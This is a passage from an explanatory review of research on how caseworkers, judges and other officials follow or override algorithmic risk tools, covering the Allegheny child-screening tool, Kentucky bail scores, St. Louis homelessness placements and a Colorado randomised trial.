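Snow's second and third conditions are the beliefs that human judgement is fallible and that the tool has something to offer. Researchers could test these conditions by showing officials how often they and the tool had each been right. The practice rounds in the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues come close to this, although the participants weren't officials.

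Watching the more accurate model make forecasts made participants less willing to use it, while watching human forecasts fail had less effect. These results don't support the idea that evidence of a tool's accuracy will persuade people to use it. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1986 that people expect an algorithm to make errors but believe a person could be perfect. If he was right, telling Joan that she misses one dangerous case in five might make her resolve to do better without making her any more willing to use the score.

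These experiments gave people accurate feedback on every forecast, which few officials get. The employment counsellors received none. Joan's feedback depends on her decisions. If she investigates because of a high score and finds a healthy child and a full fridge, she learns that the tool raised a false alarm. If she closes a case because of a low score, she may never learn whether the score was right. She will therefore see more of the tool's false alarms than of the dangers it missed, and could conclude that it is too cautious even if it misses too many dangers.

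Wan and colleagues recommend telling counsellors where they and the algorithm have each gone wrong. None of the experiments in this section tried this with officials. Such feedback could help officials use a tool better without using it more. For example, an official might learn that her overrides were usually right for one kind of family and wrong for another, which she couldn't learn from the tool's overall accuracy rate. She could then keep the good overrides and drop the rest.

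### Letting people change the output

The fourth condition has much stronger experimental support. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used. They read that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they could earn up to $5 for accurate predictions.

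Participants in three of the four groups had to commit to using either the model's predictions or their own before starting. In one of these groups, those who chose the model couldn't change its predictions, and 32% chose it. In another, they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In the third, they could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount, and 73% chose it. The groups that could make changes predicted more accurately and earned more than the group that couldn't.

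A second study, with 816 people recruited online, tested how much control people needed. When participants couldn't change the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it. When they could move predictions by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did, so the size of the limit made little difference. On average, those who chose the model moved its predictions by 5 percentiles when allowed 10, and by 1.33 when allowed 2.

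In a third study, 818 participants made ten predictions, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. This matters because seeing errors had put people off in 2015. It also suggests that Snow's conditions affect one another, since being able to modify the tool made people value it more. Limiting the size of the changes led to more accurate predictions in the second round than allowing complete freedom.

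Dietvorst and colleagues replicated the main result with a different forecasting task. They also replicated the finding about small amounts of control, this time limiting the number of changes instead of their size. These checks are useful, but they come from the same team. In another study, people also preferred the predictions of an ordinary past participant if they could adjust them. People may therefore want some control over any advice they know to be imperfect, whether it comes from software or a person.

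Relying more on the model improved participants' predictions in these studies because the model was more accurate than they were, and they had no information about the students beyond what the model used. If the model had been less accurate than the participants, the same small concession could have persuaded them to commit to bad predictions.

The limits that helped these participants could be dangerous in Joan's office. If her screen showed "investigate" for any score of 15 or more and she could change a score by only one point, she could change the outcome only for families who scored 14 or 15. If the teacher described bruises but the family scored 5, that information would make no difference.

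Joan also doesn't have to commit herself before seeing the scores, so she is most like the fourth group in the first study, who saw each of the model's predictions and could use it as they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, while those of people who hadn't seen its predictions differed by nearly 19. Officials who are already free to override a tool may have little to gain from a new right to adjust it.

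The dashboard users Snow interviewed described a different kind of control, having somebody act on their complaints about out-of-date data. The maths experiments don't test this, because they let people change one output at a time but gave them no way to report a fault in the model or have it corrected. An agency could test it by inviting comments from every team and correcting reported data errors within a week for half the teams, chosen at random. If use rose only in those teams, the response to comments would explain the increase, not the invitation to make them. Correcting the errors would also make the tool better, so the researchers would need to check whether staff had become more trusting or simply had more reason to trust it.

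For each of Snow's conditions, the experiments support different conclusions about more use and better use:

| Condition | Does changing it lead to more use? | Does it lead to better use? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the tool | Short reasons didn't clearly raise officers' trust. Nobody tested teaching officials what data a tool contains. | Lists of reasons made little overall difference to counsellors' accuracy. |
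| View of human judgement | Seeing human errors did little to shake volunteers' faith in human forecasters. These experiments include no test on officials. | Unknown |
| Value of the tool | Watching an accurate model perform made volunteers use it less. | No, because they gave up a more accurate forecaster. |
| Chance to modify | A small right to change outputs raised use sharply. Nobody tested feedback that leads to changes in the tool. | Yes, for people who knew nothing that the model didn't. |
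| Fit with expectations | Officers trusted matching advice more, but may have followed it only slightly more often. | Unknown for the police. Counsellors did worse when a listed reason conflicted with their beliefs. |

### Making people answer for accuracy

Agencies can also change what officials are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reused their simulated flight task and made some participants accountable for particular aspects of their work. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

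In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, fear of blame makes officials follow a tool too often because they face extra blame only for mistakes made against its advice. The students had to answer for mistakes whether or not they had followed the aid, so this result does not necessarily contradict the model.

In the threshold formula, extra blame for overriding a flag lowered Joan's threshold for investigating from 1 ÷ 11 to 1 ÷ 21. If her agency instead doubled the consequences of both kinds of mistake, whether or not the tool flagged the case, her threshold would stay at 1 ÷ 11 (2 ÷ 22), and she would have twice as much reason to get the decision right without any extra reason to agree with the tool.

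When Kawakami and colleagues studied Allegheny, its rules were closer to the first arrangement, because supervisors had to justify overriding the highest scores but not following them. An agency that wanted to discourage both deference and careless overrides could ask staff to explain their decisions in a random sample of all cases, including those in which they followed the tool.

The experimenters knew the correct response to every event, so an agency would find it harder to judge those reasons than they did. The agency can more easily hold Joan to account for checking the evidence than for being right. This might encourage better decisions or only lead to longer notes.

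### Deciding first and waiting

Software can also make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this in an online experiment with 199 participants. In one design, people decided before they saw the computer's suggestion and could then change their minds. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked for it. People using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation.

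That is evidence of less deference, but rejecting more wrong advice improves decisions only if people don't also reject too much good advice. Suppose Maureen used to follow every recommendation and made 80 right decisions in 100 cases, and a forced pause now leads her to correct 8 of the tool's 20 errors. She makes 85 right decisions if she also overturns 3 correct recommendations, but only 76, fewer than before the pause was introduced, if she overturns 12.

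Deciding first should help most when an official has information that the tool lacks. If Joan records her own estimate before she sees a low score, she is less likely to forget the teacher's account. In the maths experiment, people had no information of their own, and seeing the model's prediction before answering seems to have protected them from very large errors.

Recording an estimate first doesn't prevent Joan from counting the earlier referrals twice, because her estimate and the score may both draw on them. She might do better to write down only what she learned from the call, look at the score, and then ask how much the call should change it.

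In *To Trust or to Think*, users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. An agency that asks its staff which screen they like may reject the one that best protects them from the tool's mistakes. These designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. If the screen required an estimate before showing the score, Joan, with fifteen calls to get through, might type the same one every time.

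## Decision records from tools in service

Agencies record the decisions their staff make with a tool. A typical entry holds the score, the official's decision, the date and sometimes what happened afterwards to the people affected. These records cover thousands of cases that staff decided as part of their normal work, not for a study. Analysts can use them to count how often staff departed from the tool. But no record shows what the official would have done without the tool, or what would have happened to the people affected if the official had decided differently.

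### Agreement that would have happened anyway

Suppose the screen shows "investigate" and Joan sends someone to visit. The log records this as following the tool, although she may have decided to send someone while the teacher was still talking.

Records from before a tool was introduced can be used to estimate roughly how often staff would have made the same decision without it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated how the Allegheny Family Screening Tool would have scored calls that staff had handled without it. Before the tool's launch in August 2016, staff investigated 58% of the cases it would have placed in its highest-risk group. Afterwards they investigated 71%. In the later records alone, staff appear to agree with the tool in 71 of every 100 such cases, but they would probably have investigated about 58 of those anyway. The tool may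 have changed the decision in the other 13.

Thirteen is a net figure. The totals would look the same if the tool led staff to investigate 20 more families and to skip 7 they would otherwise have investigated. The estimate also assumes that nothing else changed in August 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a new policy or a different mix of calls around that time.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

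It is harder to find out whether an override was right, because the official's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If Joan sends an investigator, the agency learns what the investigator found, but if she screens the call out, it learns something only if somebody calls again.

Suppose the tool flags 100 families, and Joan investigates 70 and drops 30. A court later removes children from 14 of the 70 homes. Three of the 30 dropped families come back to the agency's attention and also lose their children. The log doesn't show whether the other 27 were safe. If they all were, Joan was right about 27 of her 30 overrides, or 90%. If the dropped families were in danger as often as the investigated ones, she was right about only 24, or 80%. She could have done worse still if she tended to drop families who were good at hiding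 abuse.

The decision can also change the outcome. A visit may lead to help that makes removal unnecessary, and an analyst who counts only removals would then class a useful visit as needless.

If calls reach officials at random, researchers can recover part of the missing information. Suppose Joan and Maureen each take 1,000 calls this way. Joan investigates 400 and finds 40 children in danger, and Maureen investigates 500 and finds 45. Since their calls were alike on average, Maureen found about 5 more children by investigating 100 more calls, so about 5% of the calls that Joan narrowly decided to drop involved a child in danger. This works only if Maureen would investigate every call that Joan would, and researchers still can't estimate the risk in calls that both would drop.

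Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that calls in Allegheny don't seem to reach screeners at random. They could therefore calculate only a range for some of their results.

### How Allegheny's tool produced a score and a flag

The first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018, contained two statistical models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the call out. The other, the placement model, predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years if staff investigated. Each model ranked children by predicted risk and scored them from 1 to 20, with about 5% of children at each score. A placement score of 20 therefore meant that the child's predicted risk was in the top 5%, and didn't directly give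 the probability of placement.

The screen showed one number for the whole call, the highest score that any child had received from either of two models, so high numbers were common. If each model gave scores of 15 or more to the top 30% of children, a family with three children had six chances of getting one. In the county's records for 2016 to 2018, 58% of the children counted as high-risk, meaning a score of 15 or above.

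If any child scored 18 or more on the placement model, the call received a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which supervisors could override in writing. The other model couldn't trigger the flag, even with a score of 19, so two families with the same number on the screen could come under different rules.

The county later changed these rules. In the version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, a screener whose call meets the high-risk conditions sees a notice instead of a number. A second notice recommends dropping some low-risk calls with no young children, and staff can ignore that one without asking anybody. It is therefore easier to keep a call that the tool recommends dropping than to drop one that it marks as high-risk, even without the blame that McLaughlin and Spiess describe.

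### When the screen showed the wrong score

For about the first year and a half, a technical fault put wrong scores on some screens. Database queries returned zeros for information the county had, such as parts of a family's history with child welfare services. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high.

The fault accidentally gave staff false scores about real children, an experiment no agency could ethically run on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study 11,802 calls from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families with open cases, and calls without a score. They then compared staff decisions with both the displayed score and the corrected one.

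| What the screen showed | What the tool should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory flag | Flag or no flag | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | No flag | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |

Staff investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, but they would have investigated many of these families without a flag. They investigated about 45% of all calls. If they would have investigated these families at the same rate without a flag, the mistaken flags led to about 12 extra investigations per 100 such cases, and fewer if these families were riskier than average.

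Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the screen showed between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, they investigated about twice as often as in other cases with the same displayed score. Investigators also offered services to more than half of the families they visited in this group, compared with 15% of the other families visited in that range. Investigators never see the score, so they weren't just agreeing with it. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear correction only in the highest range.

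The pattern shows that staff used evidence other than the score, but it doesn't show that they noticed the tool's errors. The fault affected the score and left the underlying records intact, so a screener who read the old case notes and never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. Staff may have checked the score against the file, or they may have ignored the score.

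Staff didn't ignore the tool altogether. After the launch, they investigated more of the highest-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk and moderate ones, although the overall share investigated stayed at about 45%. The share of investigated calls that led to a new case with services rose from 18% to 21%. De-Arteaga and colleagues place the staff between algorithm aversion and automation bias, which is where most of Snow's interviewees placed themselves.

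Among cases that should have carried the flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to fit into the account above, because if the flag had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, cases that lost their flag through the fault should have stayed near 58%. Perhaps having the tool made staff read every file more carefully. The fault also didn't affect families at random, since the software could replace a history with zeros only if the family had one. Families with long histories may have worried screeners for reasons unrelated to the tool.

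These screeners had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed, and they could still see those records after it was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would be as good at correcting errors.

### Three override rates for one tool

The table above implies that supervisors dropped 34% of the cases that appeared with a flag. The figure is 29% for cases that should have had a flag. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives 21%.

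All three figures count cases or children, so they don't show that a fifth or a third of the staff refused to use the tool. A few supervisors might have made most of the overrides. Cheng and colleagues counted each child in each call separately, so a family with five children counts five times as much as a family with one, even though all five children receive the same decision.

The figure of 21% is probably too low. After Cheng and colleagues finished their paper, county staff told them it was based on the wrong files, in which one child could have several identity numbers and some families with open cases weren't marked properly. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with new data. Staff seemed to have investigated 61.8% of black children and 52.8% of white children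 in the old files, compared with 50.2% and 43.1% in the new ones. If the old files overstated investigations overall by about ten points, they probably understated how often supervisors dropped flagged calls.

### Racial disparities with and without staff

Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether staff made the tool's racial disparities better or worse. They imagined a county that let the tool decide alone and investigated every call with a score of 15 or more. They then compared the gap between black and white children in that imaginary county with the gap in the real decisions. These are the results from the corrected data:

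| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

With staff involved, the gap was less than half of what the tool alone would have produced at a threshold of 15. The same was true before the data were corrected, when the gap was 9 points with staff and 20 points with the tool alone.

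The comparison isn't quite even, because following the tool at that threshold would have meant investigating about a quarter more children than staff did. But if the county had investigated only the flagged calls (last row of the table), it would have investigated far fewer children than staff did, and the gap would still have been 11.7 points. So the number of investigations doesn't by itself explain why the gap was smaller when staff decided.

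Interviews suggest one way staff narrowed the racial disparity. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post from the same project, describes a worker who searched criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If black parents in the county more often have old convictions on file, staff who discount those convictions will investigate fewer black families than they would by following the tool.

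A simpler explanation, suggested by the first two rows of the table, is that staff may have reduced the tool's disparity mainly by continuing to decide much as they had before. The gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 after it.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object to the comparison as "purely theoretical", because the county designed the tool for use with human supervision and never let it decide alone. They prefer to compare decisions made with the tool to those staff made before it was introduced. Cheng and colleagues chose their comparison because critics fear that a county short of money might one day automate the decision. Their comparison would be more useful to an agency thinking of removing staff from the decision. An agency deciding whether to buy a tool would learn more from the one Rittenhouse and colleagues prefer.

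Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019 and calculated:

change in disparity = (black rate − white rate after the tool) − (black rate − white rate before it)

Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a call involving a black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Most of the change came from the calls with the highest scores, where a gap of 9.2 points fell by 6.0. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the change to the high-risk flag, which made investigation the default for both black and white families.

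That is a much larger fall than the 0.7 points in the corrected data of Stapleton and colleagues. One team counted by call and the other by child, and their periods before the launch also differed. Stapleton's ran only from January 2015 to July 2016, while Rittenhouse's covered more than six years. Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that the overall gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then widened again, although the improvement among the highest-risk calls lasted.

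Their method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. If the county had started another effort to reduce disparities in 2016, the method would attribute the effects of that effort to the tool. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and *Better Together?* (2025) reports one from Colorado.

Rittenhouse and colleagues had a better comparison for removals from home, because Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate certain abuse allegations whatever the score. Those calls show how the gap changed where the tool had no influence. Compared with them, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size. This evidence is weaker, because the result is significant only at the 10% level.

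Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool for the county and still work with it, which is a reason to want an independent team to repeat the analysis. The smaller study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, for whom the disclosure lists no such role, gives weaker evidence in the same direction. After the launch, staff investigated slightly fewer black children and slightly more white ones.

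### Did staff and tool decide better?

A narrower gap doesn't prove that decisions improved. An agency could close the gap completely by investigating families at random.

Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy. They counted a decision to investigate as right if the child went into foster care within two years or if somebody reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to drop a call as right if neither happened. In the first data set, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff using the tool for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and staff using it for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from these data which was more accurate.

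Better data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because researchers can only see what happened after the decision staff actually made, a problem known as selective labels. When staff chose not to investigate a call that the tool would have selected for investigation, Cheng and colleagues had to judge the tool by what happened without an investigation, when foster care was less likely and another report more likely. They also judged staff by the outcomes the tool was built to predict, whereas the screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted to know whether the child was safe now.

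Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the rates of two kinds of mistake before and after the launch. The first was dropping a call about a child who went into foster care within six months. These mistakes fell from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000 calls involving white children and from 30.2 to 27.0 per 1,000 involving black children. The second was opening an investigation that confirmed none of the allegations. These fell from 217 to 178 per 1,000 calls for white children and from 248 to 202 for black children. The second kind of mistake became more common over the same period among calls that the law required the county to investigate, so a general improvement in the county's work doesn't explain the fall.

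This is the best evidence from Allegheny that staff made better decisions with the tool than without it, but it leaves out any child whose abuse nobody reported again. It also obscures a trade-off among the highest-scoring calls, where staff missed fewer children who needed removal but carried out more investigations that didn't end in removal. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much an investigation harms a family that keeps its children, which the records don't show.

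### Judges and bail in Kentucky

In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' use of a tool widened the racial gap in their decisions. The judges received a risk score and a recommendation when deciding whether a defendant had to pay bail to get out of jail before trial. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a 2019 working paper by the economist Alex Albright, the gap was larger with the tool than before it, and larger than the recommendations alone would have produced.

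De-Arteaga and colleagues report two causes from the same paper: judges in counties with more white residents followed the tool more often, and judges were more likely to override a low or moderate rating when the defendant was black.

The first cause can widen a gap even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants, and judges in both used to release 60% of them without bail. The tool recommends release for all of them. In the first county, where 900 of the defendants are white and 100 are black, judges often follow the advice and now release 80%. In the second, where there are 500 of each, judges ignore the tool and still release 60%. Across both counties, judges now release 73% of white defendants (1,020 of 1,400) and 63% of black defendants (380 of 600), a gap of about ten points where there was none before.

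The second cause is different treatment within a county, which looks more like the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for. But a judge may also have known something about a defendant that the score left out. An analyst with only the statewide log can't tell how much each cause contributed. To separate them, the analyst has to compare defendants who had the same score and appeared before the same judge.

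American courts expected these tools to reduce the number of people in jail sharply and permanently. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, some studies found no effect and others found a much smaller reduction than reformers had hoped, largely because judges differed so much in how closely they followed the advice.

Human discretion narrowed the tool's racial gap in Allegheny and widened it in Kentucky. The two systems differ in too many ways to say why. In Allegheny, a small group of screeners worked in one office and needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged call, and the total number of investigations hardly changed. Kentucky's judges worked in separate counties, and some followed the tool much more than others.

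### Spending overrides while they last

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) argue in *Budgeting Discretion* that officials can't override a tool as often as they like, because an override may use up a scarce place or a manager's patience. An official may therefore follow a tool that she thinks is wrong in order to save an override for a case that matters more. Most analysts instead treat each override as a separate judgement about one case.

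In their model, a caseworker hands out one place in each period. The standing rule gives it to the neediest household. Sometimes another household would benefit more from the place, and the caseworker can see by how much. She has a fixed number of overrides, and uses one when the gain is at least as large as this threshold:

threshold = V(periods left after this one, overrides left) − V(periods left after this one, overrides left − 1)

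V is the most benefit she can expect from the remaining periods with that many overrides. The threshold is therefore the expected benefit she would lose later by using an override now.

Suppose she has two months and one override. In half of all months, the neediest household also benefits most, so an override gains nothing. In the other half, an override gains 10 on average. If she saves it for the second month, her expected gain is 5, so she should use it in the first month if it would gain 5 or more.

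If every gain were twice as large, the threshold would double to 10, and she would override just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds at every stage of the model for a broad family of distributions. How often she overrides depends instead on the shape of the distribution. If the gains all lie between 8 and 12, she should take the first one. If nine gains in ten are 2 and the tenth is 82, the average is still 10 and the threshold still 5, but she should wait for the large one. In this model, a caseworker who rarely overrides may be saving her overrides for an emergency, and her log would look the same as that of someone who trusts the tool.

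Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there worked without an algorithm and placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offers more support but has fewer places. The researchers fitted a short decision tree to these placements, using 34 facts about each household, and treated its predictions as the usual practice. They called a placement an "override" if it differed from the tree's prediction, as about 21% of placements did.

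Caseworkers seem to have moved people towards wherever there was room. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would deny it to a household that usually would have got it were 19% lower. When 5.7 more households than usual had left emergency shelter, the odds of being denied transitional housing in this way were 16% higher.

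Overrides also varied by day and month. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. If caseworkers overrode the tool in 21% of placements from Tuesday to Friday, the Monday rate would be about 25%. Overrides were also more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most later months. The odds were 41% lower in December than in October.

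The model predicts early use of scarce resources when gains are fairly similar, but Pokharel and colleagues don't claim that it explains the weekly pattern. Fewer staff work at weekends, and households that wait until Monday may be in unusual trouble, so either could also contribute to the pattern. The finding about free places doesn't confirm the model either, since almost any theory of scarce resources would predict it.

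The word "override" is also misleading, because the caseworkers never saw the tree and so can't have rejected its advice. Some of their departures from it may be cases that a short tree predicts badly. The share of overrides was 23.4% with a simpler tree and 18.8% with a much more flexible model, although the caseworkers' decisions were the same. The study is therefore evidence about how discretion varies with circumstances, not about how people respond to software.

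De-Arteaga and colleagues think the share of calls investigated in Allegheny County stayed at about 45% because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. A log can't show whether a supervisor dropped a flagged call for lack of staff unless it also records how many investigators were free.

### Comparing override rates

An override rate depends on what the analyst counts and on what an override costs the official:

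| Record | Departures from the tool or usual practice | What a departure required |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, flag on the screen | 34% of cases | A supervisor's approval |
| Allegheny, flag on the screen by mistake | 43% of cases | A supervisor's approval |
| Allegheny, flag due on the corrected score | 29% of cases | Approval, but only if the flag appeared |
| Allegheny, Cheng and colleagues' first data | 21% of children | Approval, but only if the flag appeared |
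| St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues | 21% of households | No approval, since there was no tool |

The last two rows have the same percentage but count different things. For a decision to count in the Allegheny row, a supervisor usually had to look at a warning about a child, decide against it and write down why. The St. Louis row counts any household that a caseworker placed somewhere a decision tree, fitted years later, wouldn't have predicted.

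## Randomised trials in working agencies

In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases officials handle with a tool, so any later difference between the two groups comes from the tool or from luck, regardless of how officials say they used it. Trials avoid the main problems with decision records. The comparison group shows what staff do without the tool. Researchers also don't need to know whether each decision was right, as long as they can find out what later happened to everyone, including the children whose families nobody visited.

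Such a trial measures the effect of having access to a tool, not of following it. If Joan could see the score for half of her calls but never looked at it, the trial would correctly show that access made no difference.

### The Colorado child-protection trial

The February 2026 version of *Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a trial in a large Colorado county. Three or four teams of about five social workers met there every weekday morning. For each call to the hotline, somebody read out the allegation, and the team looked up the family's history and talked until everyone agreed on what to do. They sent an investigator in about 30% of cases.

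The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of going into foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the household's past contact with child welfare services, which staff could also look up, and didn't use the new allegation. Teams opened the tool after hearing the allegation. Managers encouraged them to look at the score but didn't require them to, and no score obliged them to investigate.

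The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. The software showed scores only for randomly selected households, and each household stayed in the same group if it was reported again. When scores were available, teams wrote them in their notes in at least 73% of cases.

Grimon and Mills then obtained hospital records from the whole state. They had preregistered six kinds of hospital visit as possible signs of abuse or neglect. They counted visits starting 30 days after the call, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

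| Kind of visit | Per 100 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority | 54.3 | −6.9 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 (12%) | 0.335 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 (44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (34%) | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by the hospital | 1.2 | −0.2 (16%) | 0.585 |

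All six kinds of visit became less common with the tool, but none of the changes is significant at the usual level of 0.05. Grimon and Mills therefore combined the six into a harm index. For each kind of visit they calculated:

standardised visits = (child's visits − control group's average) ÷ control group's standard deviation

Dividing each result by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely children differ from the average, lets a rare kind of visit count as much as a common one. The researchers averaged each child's six results into an index and put it on the same scale. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the tool (p = 0.046).

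Children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children, about nine times the tool's effect of 0.05. Teams wrote down the score in 73% of cases. If they looked at it only in those cases, and access had no effect in the others, the effect where they looked was 0.05 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

### An effect that may rest on twenty children

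Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes in advance but not the index. They tried four other ways of combining the visits, and harm fell under all four, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.100. The fall therefore isn't a product of the choice of index, though that choice affects whether it is statistically significant.

A result this close to the threshold for significance is also likely to overstate the true effect. The estimate has a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of 0.025, so the fall had to be at least 0.049 to be significant. If the true fall were 0.02, a trial of this size could have found a significant fall only if its estimate was more than twice the true figure. Another county that adopts the tool would probably see a smaller benefit than this trial estimated.

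The improvement also seems to come largely from a few children. The 1% of the whole sample with the most harm included 1.5% of children in the group without the tool and about 0.6% of those in the group with it (p = 0.004). The difference is roughly 20 children, and Grimon and Mills hadn't registered this outcome. Children in the top 1% had a harm index between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean. By a rough calculation, keeping 20 children out of the top 1% would account for the entire effect if they would otherwise have averaged about 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. When the index counted only whether a child had made each kind of visit, not how often, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance.

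Grimon and Mills base their estimate of savings on the same 20 children. They multiply 20 by $62,500, a low estimate of what a maltreated child costs the public, to get $1.25 million, and compare this with costs of about $280,000 over two years. The calculation assumes that the tool saved each child from maltreatment altogether, but they acknowledge that many may already have been victims.

The randomisation also had faults. The tool's developers ran the randomisation and accidentally overwrote some families' group assignments, so Grimon and Mills had to exclude 238 children. An attempt to fix the error moved 80 children from the control group to the tool group during the trial. If none of these 80 would otherwise have made any of the six kinds of visit, the effect shrinks to 0.041 (p = 0.101). That assumption is extreme, and the opposite one would make the effect much larger. The January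 2025 version of *Better Together?* reported a 29% fall in injuries. Grimon and Mills have since corrected at least one earlier draft by removing 544 children whose teams never consulted the tool.

Several checks support the result. The share of children who went to hospital for any reason hardly changed, and neither did the number of low-priority visits, so families probably weren't just avoiding doctors. For 11% of children in the tool group, the team tried to view a score but the software failed to show one. These children fared about as badly as the control group, which is what we would expect if seeing the score was what helped. But this comparison is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the main result.

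Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the tool's developers, but the trial is part of a research programme run by Rhema Vaithianathan, the tool's lead developer, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein also co-wrote the favourable Allegheny analysis with Rittenhouse. The developers couldn't influence the hospital records, which is a good reason to trust those more than the agency's own measures of success.

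### The same number of visits to different families

Teams with the tool didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. The tool could still help by changing which families they chose among those with the same score. Suppose that ten families score 20 and a team visits three of them. Without the tool it visits the Adams, Baker and Clark families, and with the tool it visits the Clark, Davis and Evans families. It visits 30% of the families both times, but the second choice is better if the Davis and Evans children are in more danger than the Adams and Baker children.

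Grimon and Mills looked for this kind of change in several ways. Among children whose families the team decided not to investigate on the first call, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Before the teams made their decisions, the children in cases with the tool faced the same average risks as those in cases without it, so teams with the tool had probably chosen safer children not to investigate. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children whose families they visited when the team had the tool, and 6% when it didn't. The county didn't give investigators the score, so they had little reason to look harder for injuries when the team had the tool.

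Another comparison measured recent harm by hospital visits in the six months before the call, which teams couldn't see. Among the quarter of children with the highest scores, teams without the tool investigated children who had suffered less recent harm than those they didn't investigate. With the tool, this difference almost disappeared. By this measure, the tool seems to have helped mainly by keeping teams from choosing the wrong families.

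Sending investigators to different families reduces total harm only if some children benefit from a visit more than others. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams considered how much good a visit would do, while the score measured only the level of risk. For example, 30% of the children with the highest score had had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little.

The teams' discussion notes offer some evidence of how their thinking changed. Grimon and Mills used a program to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tested whether the topics could predict which teams had the tool. Given one note from a team with the tool and one from a team without it, the program would correctly tell which was which about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, so the discussions differed only slightly.

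They then counted words they thought the tool might encourage. The share of cases that mentioned siblings, other children or custody rose from 59% to 63% (p = 0.059), and the share that used words about time, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69% (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to ask what had changed. If Joan's team sees a score of 17, for instance, it might spend less time counting old referrals and more time asking whether the mother's new partner has moved in.

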